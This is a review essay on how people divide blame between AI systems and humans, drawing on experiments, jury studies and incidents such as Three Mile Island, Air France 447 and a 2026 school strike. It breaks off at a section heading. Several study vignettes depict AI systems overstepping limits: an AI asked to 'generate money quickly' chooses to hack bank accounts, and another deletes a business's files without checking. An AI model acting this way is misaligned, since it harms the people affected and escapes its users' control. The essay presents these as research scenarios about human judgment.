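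After a bad outcome, people who had worked with a computer similar to themselves were less likely to blame it, and more likely to blame themselves, than people who had worked with a dissimilar one. After a good outcome, they were also more willing to give the computer credit. This fits the need for coherence fairly well, since it is awkward to like a partner and also think that it let you down. The idea that people simply work out who had control explains this less well, because resembling its user doesn't change how much control a computer has.

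But Moon and Nass also found that people with more control over the outcome attributed it more to themselves, whether it was good or bad. Someone who only wanted to protect her self-image would take more of the credit but not more of the blame. The experiment therefore suggests that people follow the facts about control to some extent, and that their feelings about the computer also affect whom they blame.

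In *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, Serenko and Cocosila (2004) gave 30 university students four short stories about the animated assistants in Microsoft Office. In two stories, the user asked the assistant for help and either found the information or didn't. In the other two, the assistant offered a useful or useless tip without being asked. Serenko and Cocosila conclude that people blame themselves for a failure when they had asked for help, and blame the assistant when it started the interaction. However, the differences supporting this conclusion were small and not statistically significant.

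*Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007), a larger follow-up with 202 Office users, better supports a similar idea. The more autonomous the assistant was, the more users blamed it for failures and credited it with successes. An assistant that acts on its own has more influence over the result, so these users may have been judging sensibly. They also did not always credit themselves with success and blame the assistant for failure.

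In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate, then told them they had ranked either first or 68th out of 74 players, regardless of how they had done. Losing had no significant effect on how strongly the students agreed that the app had acted deliberately, or that they themselves had been in control. Less sociable students saw less intention in the app when they had lost than when they had won. If people attribute minds to machines in order to blame them, these students should have seen more intention after losing. But a sample of 31 is too small to settle much, and losing a treasure hunt may not make people want something to blame.

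In *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), a preliminary study, people blamed themselves less for taking bad advice from a computer than from a person. This is a little surprising. If people need someone to bear the blame, and a computer supposedly can't share it as a person can, they should have blamed themselves more for following the computer's advice. They may have thought that the computer deserved some blame after all, or that the mistake was just bad luck. Differences in the other emotions the study measured might have helped to decide between these explanations, but it found no significant ones.

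*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) used real money to test whether people can escape blame by handing a decision to a machine. The 149 participants, in Germany, each solved ten logic puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine if another participant got a bonus. The substitute was another person for some participants and, for others, an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to do as well as the humans in the room. Participants whose bonus was at stake could reward or fine the person who had made the choice, by up to four euros.

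Whether people had delegated made no significant difference when the outcome was good, but when it was bad, those who had delegated fared significantly better if a machine had caused the failure. So the blame for a machine's mistake didn't automatically go to the person who had delegated. But the participants apparently didn't anticipate this advantage, because they were no more inclined to delegate to machines than to people. This counts against the idea that they were choosing machines as scapegoats, though they might have done so if they had been risking someone's health rather than a small bonus.

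### Working out who had control

The main alternative to the coherence theory is that people try to work out who had control and then assign blame accordingly. The path model of Malle and colleagues, in which blame comes last, is the most detailed version. On this view, people may blame a computer more when it acts on its own because it really did have more to do with the result.

*Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) distinguishes what information people use in moral judgments from how they process it. In both accounts, people use information about control. The accounts differ on whether wanting to blame a person or machine also changes how much control they seem to have had.

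*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether people are reasoning about what happened or looking for someone to blame. In the basic scenario, a human gives an AI system a harmless goal and the system uses illegal means to achieve it. Participants saw the AI as more of a cause than the human and blamed it more. Changing the AI's degree of agency also changed how much of a cause they thought it was, as we would expect if they were working out who had control. Yet when the human and the AI made the same decision, participants preferred to blame the human. Perhaps they wanted a culprit who could really be guilty, but they may simply have reasoned that the human understood the decision better.

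The two accounts do make different predictions if researchers change one thing at a time:

| What the researchers change | If people seek coherence | If people infer control |
|---|---|---|
| How badly the victim suffers | They see more knowledge or control in whoever they blame | They see the same knowledge and control |
| Whether there is a human to blame | They see more of a mind in the machine when there isn't | They see the same mind in the machine |
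| Whether the deployer had a selfish reason for using the machine, with no effect on how it worked | They see the deployer as more of a cause if the reason was selfish | They see the deployer as the same cause |
| Whether people say what the machine knew before or after they decide on blame | Their later answers fit their verdict better | Their answers are the same |

To test these predictions, experimenters must tell participants from the start how the machine worked and what everyone involved did, because a bad outcome can be real evidence of carelessness. Without this information, someone who reads that a patient died might reasonably conclude that the software was worse than she had thought.

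Experiments on robots and AI systems bear on some of these points but don't settle which account is right. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone falls ill, people look beyond the robot for a guilty human. That would support coherence, but Stuart and Kneer thought of this explanation only after seeing their results. In Lima and colleagues' story, the hospital got extra blame for the patient's death, which would also fit a search for someone who can be guilty. To separate the two accounts, we would need to know whether the death also made the hospital seem to have had more control.

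Kneer and Christen's participants held a general more responsible when he sent an AI pilot than when he sent a human one. They seem to have moved blame to a person, but the result can also be explained without any wish for coherence. Participants may have thought that a general has more control over what happens when he sends a machine than when he sends an officer with a conscience.

### Living with the contradiction

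Some people may not feel much need to resolve the conflict. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), participants held AI assistants partly responsible for what happened, yet strongly insisted that the assistants were only tools. This was true whether the assistants communicated by speech or by touch. Longin told PsyPost, in *Held responsible yet mere tools* (2023), that people see such assistants as something between a tool and a human agent.

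Even if people have a strong need for coherence, these participants may have kept both beliefs because the two don't conflict. A tool can be partly responsible in the sense that it helped cause an outcome, and someone who means only that has no inconsistency to resolve. But active assistants got more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, which is harder to explain if participants were just reporting causes. Longin speculates that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, and so credit a machine more readily than they blame it.

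Lima, Cha and colleagues found a sharper conflict. Their participants wanted to punish machines even though they attributed no mental state to them. If people need moral coherence, these participants should gradually either see more of a mind in the machines or lose interest in punishing them. A survey that asks people only once can't show whether this happens.

*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, comes closest to a direct test of moral coherence in judgments about machines. It induced cognitive conflict in people who were judging AI advisors, and the conflict increased their trust in the advisors. This is some evidence that conflict affects how people judge machines, but people can trust a machine more without changing their minds about whether it can be guilty. The best evidence for moral coherence still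 comes from judgments about human beings and political issues, and applying it to computers is mostly a plausible extension.

Researchers could test it with the hospital's software. They could describe exactly how it ranks patients, ask people how much it understands about illness, and then tell some of them that the patient recovered and others that he died. If those who hear about the death now think the software understood more, the wish to blame has probably changed their view of the machine. They could then tell half of this group about a director who had ignored complaints, and see whether having a person to blame reverses the change.

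## How blame is divided between a system and the people around it

A developer built the screening program that rejected the accountant, and a manager bought it. If people think there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, the more they blame the program, the less they blame the company, so the company has a reason to encourage them to blame the software. If they don't think the amount is fixed, they can blame the program as harshly as they like without blaming anyone else less.

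Results depend partly on how researchers ask about blame. Some have participants rate each party separately, for example from 0 to 100. Others have them divide 100% of the blame among the parties, as American jurors often do when several people share the fault for an injury. With the second method, assigning more blame to one party leaves less for the others, whether or not participants think of blame that way.

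### An AI system that robs a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado told 50 people about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself that the most efficient way is to hack into bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated the blame for Henry and the AI system on separate scales, giving the system an average of 78.4 points and Henry 45.

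Carro and Lagnado ran four more experiments with different participants, varying who chose what and who else was involved. The table shows the average blame in seven of their versions.

| What happened | AI system | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack the bank | 47.5 | 86.8 | |
| User asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 73.8 | 49.7 | |
| AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 73.2 | 49.4 | |
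| AI told the user to hack the bank, and he did | 57.3 | 87.1 | |
| AI told the user to make money, and he chose to hack | 25.9 | 93.9 | |
| User told the AI to hack; developer had ignored its own test results | 49.2 | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| AI chose to hack; developer had skipped proper testing | 68.5 | 36.4 | 82.2 |

When Henry chose the means himself, he got far more blame than the AI, which reverses the result of the first experiment. In the first three rows, the AI's and Henry's blame add up to about 134, 123 and 123 points, totals that do not differ significantly. These rows alone could reflect participants splitting a fixed amount of blame between the two, but they could also reflect Henry's conduct, which changed from one version to another. Someone who orders a crime deserves more blame than someone who makes a vague request, however much the AI gets.

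The total blame can grow when the story includes a developer. In one version, Henry orders the hack, and the developer has released the AI despite finding in tests that it could suggest ways to attack banks. Participants gave this developer almost 78 points of blame without giving Henry or the AI any less.

In the other story, the developer has skipped proper testing and the AI chooses to hack. Henry's blame was 36.4, compared with 49.7 when the story had no developer, while the AI's fell from 73.8 to 68.5, which was not significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans. The evidence for this is thin. Their test found no significant difference between the developer's effect on Henry and on the AI, and Henry's own drop only just reached significance. Also, only the story without a developer mentioned that Henry wanted the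 money for a political campaign. In the first experiment, which didn't mention a campaign either, Henry's blame was 45. His blame in the story with the developer was about nine points lower than that, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of this size.

The last experiment also counts against their conclusion. It described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame for his vague request fell to 28.2, even though no new person entered the story. When he had ordered the hack, splitting the AI in two made no significant difference to his blame. It seems that people blame Henry heavily when he is plainly guilty, whoever else is involved, and that other suspects reduce his blame only when it is unclear what he did wrong.

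### Giving the machine a hobby

In 2020, Stanford's medical centre gave early doses of the COVID-19 vaccine to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, although the list for those doses included some administrators and people working from home. Its leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms", and protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) uses this case to introduce the worry that a company could escape blame by presenting its software as having a mind.

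In the first of Joo's three studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app labelling a man's African American friends as gorillas. They divided responsibility among four parties, giving an average of 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. They also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company.

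Joo tested whether perceived mind was the cause by varying it in another study. In the scenario, an AI system shows violent videos to a three-year-old. Some of the 101 participants read that the AI is called Tony, can make intentional decisions and likes to play the guitar. Participants assigned Tony 10.2% of the responsibility, compared with 5.8% for a nameless AI. The company's share was 23.2% with Tony and 29.5% with the nameless AI, and the other parties' shares did not change significantly.

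In the remaining study, Joo had 163 people rate each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. Again, an AI with a name and a hobby got more blame (3.0 compared with 2.4), but the company did not get less (6.0 compared with 5.6, not a significant difference). This fits Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha's finding that people who blame an AI system still blame its developer or deployer.

Because the shares must add up to 100%, any increase in Tony's share must reduce someone else's, but that does not explain why the reduction fell mostly on the company. Joo suggests that the roles of programmers and governments are clearer, which makes it harder for them to claim that the AI acted independently. That is plausible, but the result is fragile. It reached significance only because Joo tested for a decrease alone, and a test for a change in either direction would have missed the usual threshold. Even if the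 effect is real, giving its software Tony's personality would lower a company's share of the responsibility by only about six percentage points, leaving it with more than twice Tony's share.

### Taking the machine off the list

Jurors in an American court can't assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated what jurors do with the blame they would otherwise have given it. Each of their 199 American participants acted as a juror in two of four cases, all involving accidental harm. In one case, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it. In another, an AI system deletes a business's files after the man in charge of the server ignored two emails recommending backups.

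The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the system's deployer, its user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Some clearly thought of it as acting on its own. One juror gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed this.

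Jurors blamed the AI in nearly 40% of their answers about the manuscript and the lost files, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, but in only about 16% and 10% of their answers about the other two cases, where the deployer had not. This may simply be because jurors saw more wrong with the AI systems in the first two cases, one of which had itself deleted the files. The pattern would also fit if jurors blamed the AI mainly to spare the deployer, since they would have more reason to do so when the deployer was partly at fault.

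Unlike Joo, Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blame and perceived mind. The fault that jurors gave the AI correlated at 0.12 with how much they thought AI systems could plan and control themselves, and at 0.11 with how much they thought such systems could feel. But the studies measured different things, since Joo asked about the AI in the story and Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems that jurors used in daily life.

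The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not bear any fault and asked them to divide 100% of the fault among the other three. They call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. The amount of leakage depends on how we measure it, as one juror's answers about the manuscript show.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
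| Juror's first answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer took over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | |
| If all three shares grew in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | |
| Juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | |

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share. The victim's fault rose by 15 points and the user's by 10, so 25 points leaked, which is more than the 15 the AI had. The juror took the other 10 from the deployer, although the only change was that the AI could no longer bear fault.

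Under the proportional measure, the three remaining parties should instead keep the same shares relative to each other. If the AI had *a* percent, each party's first share is multiplied by 100/(100 − *a*), which here is 100/85. The victim's expected share rises from 10% to 11.8%, and the juror's second answer of 25% is 13.2 points above that. The user's 45% is 3.8 points above the expected 41.2%. By this measure, about 17 points leaked in total.

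Two other jurors began with the same figures. One moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer, so there was no leakage by either measure. The other answered 12, 47 and 41, which counts as leakage by the absolute measure but is only what we would expect from scaling up the other shares in proportion to replace the AI's 15 points.

Nguyen and colleagues count each juror's answers about one case as a record. In 97 records, the juror had given the AI some fault, and 71 of these (73%) showed absolute leakage. The proportional measure doesn't work for the two records in which the juror had given the AI all the fault. Of the other 95 records, 26 (27%) showed proportional leakage.

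The lower figure better indicates whether jurors changed their minds about who was at fault. A juror who says both times that the user is nearly as much to blame as the deployer has not shifted blame to the user in particular. The higher figure matters more if we think a company should answer for its AI system as it does for an employee, because then even a juror who scales up everyone's blame reduces the victim's compensation.

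Both figures may be too high, because people seldom give exactly the same percentages twice. Nguyen and colleagues ignored changes of up to one point, or up to a tenth of the AI's original share if that was larger, but they had no comparison group that answered again without hearing that the AI could not bear fault. Jurors also had to give the AI's share to somebody, even if they would rather have said that part of the harm was nobody's fault.

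### One driver or two

Experiments on automated cars seem to give conflicting results on whether people blame the machine more or less than a human. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described cars with two drivers, a main driver and a standby who should step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In one kind of accident, the main driver is about to hit a pedestrian and neither driver swerves. The table shows how 786 Americans judged the drivers in 2017. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and combines blame with causal responsibility, because people answered the two questions similarly.

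| Main driver and standby | Main driver | Standby |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The machine got less blame for the same mistake when its partner was a human than when its partner was another machine. The human got about the same amount of blame with either partner. The machine's blame did not fall in this way when only one driver was at fault. When the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, people gave a machine standby 83.9 points of blame and a human standby 86.9.

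Participants rated machines and humans as equally competent, so a belief that machines drive worse does not seem to explain why they get less blame. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with car makers when a human driver has also made a mistake. They cite a fatal 2016 crash in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver braked for a truck. The press soon spread a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for it.

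*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found the opposite, that overall people blame machines somewhat more than humans. In its two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, a human or a machine drove alone and made the same mistake. Participants blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was more difficult. They also thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake, so expecting it to drive better can't be why they blamed it more. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard, though their data can't confirm this.

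The two sets of results mostly agree. A machine that drives alone gets at least as much blame as a human would, and less when a human beside it also did something wrong. In a second experiment by Awad and colleagues, a lone machine and a lone human who failed to swerve both got about 76 points. Franklin and colleagues' participants judged the lone machine more harshly, but the difference was small and the stories differed.

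When people can rate each party separately, the total blame can rise or fall. A lone human driver got about 76 points, and two human drivers who made the same mistake got about 74 each. Henry got just as much blame for ordering the hack when a reckless developer was also to blame. People sometimes blame one party less because of another, but the lost blame need not go to anyone else. Machines that shared a car with a careless human lost between 10 and 15 points, and the humans gained hardly any. The total is fixed when people have to divide 100% of the blame, as some questionnaires artificially require and many juries must do in practice.

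### The nearest human

When an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, and this protects the technology's reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one of the tanks, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was mainly due to human error. It later became known that managers had let problems with a clogged pipe continue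 for weeks, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

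Unlike ordinary scapegoating, a moral crumple zone does not require anyone to be looking for a scapegoat. Under the American rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Yet pilots who mostly watch an autopilot lose practice at flying, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

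Sometimes people do blame the machine. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the *New York Times* used the phrase "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and that the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries. She expects moral crumple zones mostly after accidents that are widely publicised before anyone has worked out what happened. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, a preliminary official report described how the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian.

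Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are. The operators in them also made real mistakes, and it is hard to say how much blame they deserved. The experiments give the idea mixed support. Awad and colleagues' participants blamed a machine less when a human had also failed, which protects the technology as Elish predicts, but they did not shift that blame to the human.

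Henry fits the theory less well. In the version where the developer skipped testing, Henry also went grocery shopping while the AI system worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it. He was the nearest human, but participants blamed him much less than they blamed the developer or the AI. Perhaps they didn't see an ordinary user as an operator, since nobody had trained or paid him to watch the system.

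### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the American military's AI targeting system, had recommended the site as a target.

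People began to connect the strike with AI before they knew much about its causes. Within a month, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covered calls in Congress for the Pentagon to publish its investigation. The Pentagon still had not published it in late October.

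Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg about flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. A newsletter that opposes the Trump administration summarised these findings under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline leaves out three of the four causes and changes the meaning of the fourth. Officials who say the military relied too much on AI are criticising the people who relied on it, but the headline makes it sound as if they blamed the software.

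David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting, but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, the fault may not lie only with whoever approved the strike. That person may deserve blame for not checking the target, but whoever cut the staff may also deserve blame for leaving too few people to check it, and Maven may have been badly designed. Blaming a person would reduce the blame on the AI only if there were a fixed amount to divide, though someone may still blame one to draw attention away from the other.

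If Elish is right, an officer near the end of the chain could end up with most of the blame. We can't tell yet whether this will happen, because we don't know who saw which information or how long they had to consider it.

### Do people want a culprit or work out who had control?

These results help test whether people seek moral coherence or infer blame from who had control. Much of the evidence fits the inference account. Participants blamed Henry more when he chose the crime himself, and they blamed drivers of both kinds less for mistakes in difficult situations. Nguyen and colleagues also asked their jurors whether each person or company had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. When two parties had both contributed by accident, the one with more of the last two features, duty and ability, got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% if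 each juror's percentages were shuffled at random. But when two parties had the same features, jurors gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, so something besides these answers must have affected how they divided the fault.

Joo's results don't favour either account. The inference account also predicts more blame, because reading that Tony makes intentional decisions gives people a reason to blame him.

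The two-driver cars are harder for the inference account to explain. The machine makes the same mistake whoever its partner is, and people think it just as competent as a human, yet they blame it less when a human has also failed. We would expect this if people prefer to blame someone who can really be guilty. That preference would also explain why the machine gets full blame when the human beside it did nothing wrong, since there is then no guilty human to blame. Participants even saw the machine as less of a cause when a human was also at fault, which suggests that their view of the facts had changed to fit whom they wanted to blame. They may instead have assumed that a human is supposed to supervise a machine, which would make the machine less responsible for the outcome. The stories did say whose job it was to step in, but participants may not have taken this into account.

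The jurors who had to reassign the AI's share provide a similar test. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person, but nothing new about what the author or the editor did. If they were dividing blame only by control, they should have kept the other shares in proportion or given more to the deployer, who had the most control over the AI. In 27% of the records, they did neither. The juror who raised the victim's fault from 10% to 25% may have come to think the author had been careless, but we don't know, because Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their questions about duty and ability.

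In a final round, the researchers told the jurors how their percentages would affect who had to pay. One juror had given the deployer 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript. After learning that a defendant with at least 51% might have to pay all the damages, the juror raised the deployer's share to exactly 51%. In explaining the change, the juror did not mention money and assumed that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not among the facts of the case. It looks very much as if the juror chose a verdict and then found facts to support it. However, jurors crossed such a threshold in only 10 of the 258 records where they had learned about one, compared with 3 of 131 where they had not.

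## Judging people by intention and machines by outcome

The computer science students of 1995 mostly blamed people for negligence and computers for taking part in the harm. Much larger experiments have since compared how people judge humans and machines. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and four colleagues summarize their results as a rule that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The rule fits accidents and discrimination fairly well, but it is less exact than it sounds and poorly fits some of the best-known experiments on moral dilemmas.

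### The same act by a person and by a machine

Hidalgo and colleagues wrote dozens of short stories, each with one version about a person and one about a machine. They randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to read about one or the other, so nobody directly compared the two. Between 150 and 200 people read each version, and for most stories they rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the act was.

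In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. Either a politician or an algorithm, depending on the version, chooses between saving half of them for certain and trying to evacuate everyone with a 50% chance of success. Some participants read that the evacuation was tried and failed, killing many people. They thought the choice was equally intentional in both versions, but they saw it as more harmful and less morally right when the algorithm made it. They were also more likely to say they would have made the same choice when the decision-maker was the politician.

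Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that a politician who fails at least tried to do the right thing, while an algorithm that fails looks defective. This is close to the contrast between the juridical and the computational standard. But when the evacuation succeeded, participants again rated the politician much more highly, although the algorithm had also saved everyone. If they had judged the algorithm only by its outcome, they should have rated it very highly too. They saw the politician's success as more intentional, which may be why they gave him more credit.

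In four other stories, a supermarket's driver or driverless car hits a pedestrian or a dog, either because the victim runs into the road or because the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree. Participants judged the human driver more favourably. When the car drove itself, they also thought the accident was slightly more harmful and tended to see slightly more intention behind it. People seem to treat this kind of accident as bad luck when a person is driving and as an error when a machine is.

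The stories about discrimination had the opposite result. In one, an audit finds that a company's new hiring manager or hiring algorithm never selects Hispanic candidates, even when they are as qualified as the others. Other versions concerned African American or Asian candidates, and other stories covered university admissions, pay rises and policing. Participants saw more intention in the people than in the machines every time, and generally judged the people's conduct to be worse. Most of these differences were small, and the largest were in the admissions stories.

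Two stories about the American flag suggest that the difference depends on intention. Participants thought it was more wrong for a family's human cleaner to wipe the bathroom floor with an old flag than for a robot to do it. But they judged human workers and autonomous machines about equally when a demolition crew failed to notice a flag on a school's rooftop flagpole and buried it in the rubble.

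### A formula for wrongness

To summarise all this, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 27,000 individual responses, once for the stories about people and once for those about machines:

*W* = *c* + *b*₁*H* + *b*₂*I* + *b*₃*HI*

*W* is how wrong a participant thought the act was, from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong). *H* and *I* are the participant's ratings of harm and intention, also from 0 to 1, and *c* is a starting point. The last term multiplies harm by intention, so it is large only when an act seems both harmful and deliberate. The simpler version of their model gives these weights:

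| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (*b*₁) | 0.182 | 0.345 |
| Intention (*b*₂) | −0.163 | −0.168 |
| Harm × intention (*b*₃) | 0.513 | 0.303 |

If an act is completely unintentional, only the first weight matters, and harm counts nearly twice as much against a machine as against a person. If an act is as harmful as possible, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.350 to the wrongness of a person's act (0.513 − 0.163) but only 0.135 to the wrongness of a machine's. If an act is harmless, intention makes it look slightly better whether a person or a machine did it, presumably because people approve of deliberate good deeds.

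Participants cared a great deal about the outcome even when they judged a person, and they gave some weight to a machine's apparent intentions too. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in how wrong participants judged an act to be, for both people and machines. Intention alone explained no more than 2% for either, because the best and the worst acts are both deliberate.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, fitted the same formula to the answers of 625 people in Britain. With their estimates, we can calculate complete scores:

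- People: *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*
- Machines: *W* = 0.199 + 0.334*H* + 0.216*I* + 0.158*HI*

Here intention makes an act look worse even when it does no harm, probably because none of the nine stories described a good deed. The following table uses invented ratings of harm and intention, with wrongness calculated from the formulas.

| Invented case | Harm | Intention | Wrongness |
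|---|---|---|---|
| Person causes a serious accident | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Machine causes the same accident | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Person rejects applicants unfairly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Machine does the same, and seems equally deliberate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Machine does the same, and seems less deliberate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The machine's accident looks worse mainly because its formula gives more weight to harm, which accounts for 0.10 of the 0.12 difference. With unfair rejections, the person and the machine get almost the same score if both seem equally deliberate. Most of the difference in these cases appears only when people see less intention in the machine, as they did in the experiments.

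The formula assumes that people first work out how harmful and intentional an act was and then decide how wrong it was. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption", because the ratings of harm and intention depended on whether the story was about a person or a machine. Participants thought a driverless car's accident was more harmful than a driver's, though the injuries were the same, so the harm ratings don't measure the outcome alone. If people seek moral coherence, some participants may have decided that the car was in the wrong and then exaggerated the damage. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the injuries and the agent's intentions directly instead of relying on participants' ratings.

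### Less outrage at biased algorithms

Bigman and colleagues found that people are less outraged by an AI system that discriminates than by a human who does, according to *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025). This fits the smaller differences in wrongness that Hidalgo and colleagues found, and Lima and colleagues' finding that a discriminatory reason hardly affected how much people blamed a hiring system.

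One likely reason is that people think discrimination is worst when it comes from contempt. A manager who never interviews Hispanic applicants seems to dislike them, but a program can produce the same pattern without anyone disliking them. *How Humans Judge Machines* gives the example of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that a computer can calculate with them. If the text used to build them mostly shows women cooking and cleaning, the calculations may produce the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The program has then copied a prejudice from the text without having any motive to prefer men.

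This is a good reason to resent the program less, but a worse reason to be less concerned about what happened, since the accountant loses the job either way and one program can reject applicants at many companies. Whether the company escapes blame depends on whether people direct their anger at it instead of the program. In another set of stories by Hidalgo and colleagues, either a person or an AI system designs an advertisement that shocks the public. Participants gave the company more of the responsibility when the designer was an AI system. If people react to discrimination in the same way, they may direct some of their anger about a biased program at the company using it. But participants who read the discrimination stories answered questions only about the manager or the algorithm, so we don't know whether this happens.

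Despite judging the people more harshly, participants did not want to replace them with algorithms. Someone can think a prejudiced recruiter behaved worse than a biased program and still prefer that a human make the decision.

### Machines with more agency

If people judge machines differently because they see less of a mind in them, they should judge a machine more like a human when it seems more capable. Zhang and colleagues tested this by describing a character called Alice to participants. In one version she was a human, and in the other four she was a machine described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants then judged her conduct in nine stories, most of them from the earlier book.

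More agency made judgments of the machine more like those of the human. The researchers give these formulas for the machines:

- Low agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I*
- High agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*

With the earlier invented accident (harm 0.8, intention 0.1), the low-agency machine scores 0.52, the high-agency machine 0.42 and the person 0.38. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the average distance from the human formula, across all possible ratings of harm and intention, was 0.068 for low-agency machines and 0.030 for high-agency ones.

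They conclude that agency makes people care less about the harm a machine does and more about its intentions. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on how they simplified their formulas, keeping only the terms that were significant in both of their statistical models. If we put the other terms back, for a machine with no perceived experience and a typical amount of harm, intention counts about as much for a high-agency machine as for a low-agency one in one model (0.25 for both). In the other model, it counts for less (0.26 compared with 0.41). The safer conclusion is that people are more forgiving of accidents by high-agency machines.

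Experience had no effect that held up in both models. This agrees with Kneer and Stuart's finding that giving a farming robot emotions did not significantly change how much people blamed it. But Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) found in *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human* that people credited robots with more moral knowledge and desire after reading an emotional backstory about them. People who think a robot knows right from wrong have a reason to hold it to a stricter standard, so feelings may matter indirectly. Zhang and colleagues measured experience by asking about fear, awareness and personality, and they suggest guilt or remorse might matter more.

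### One miner or four

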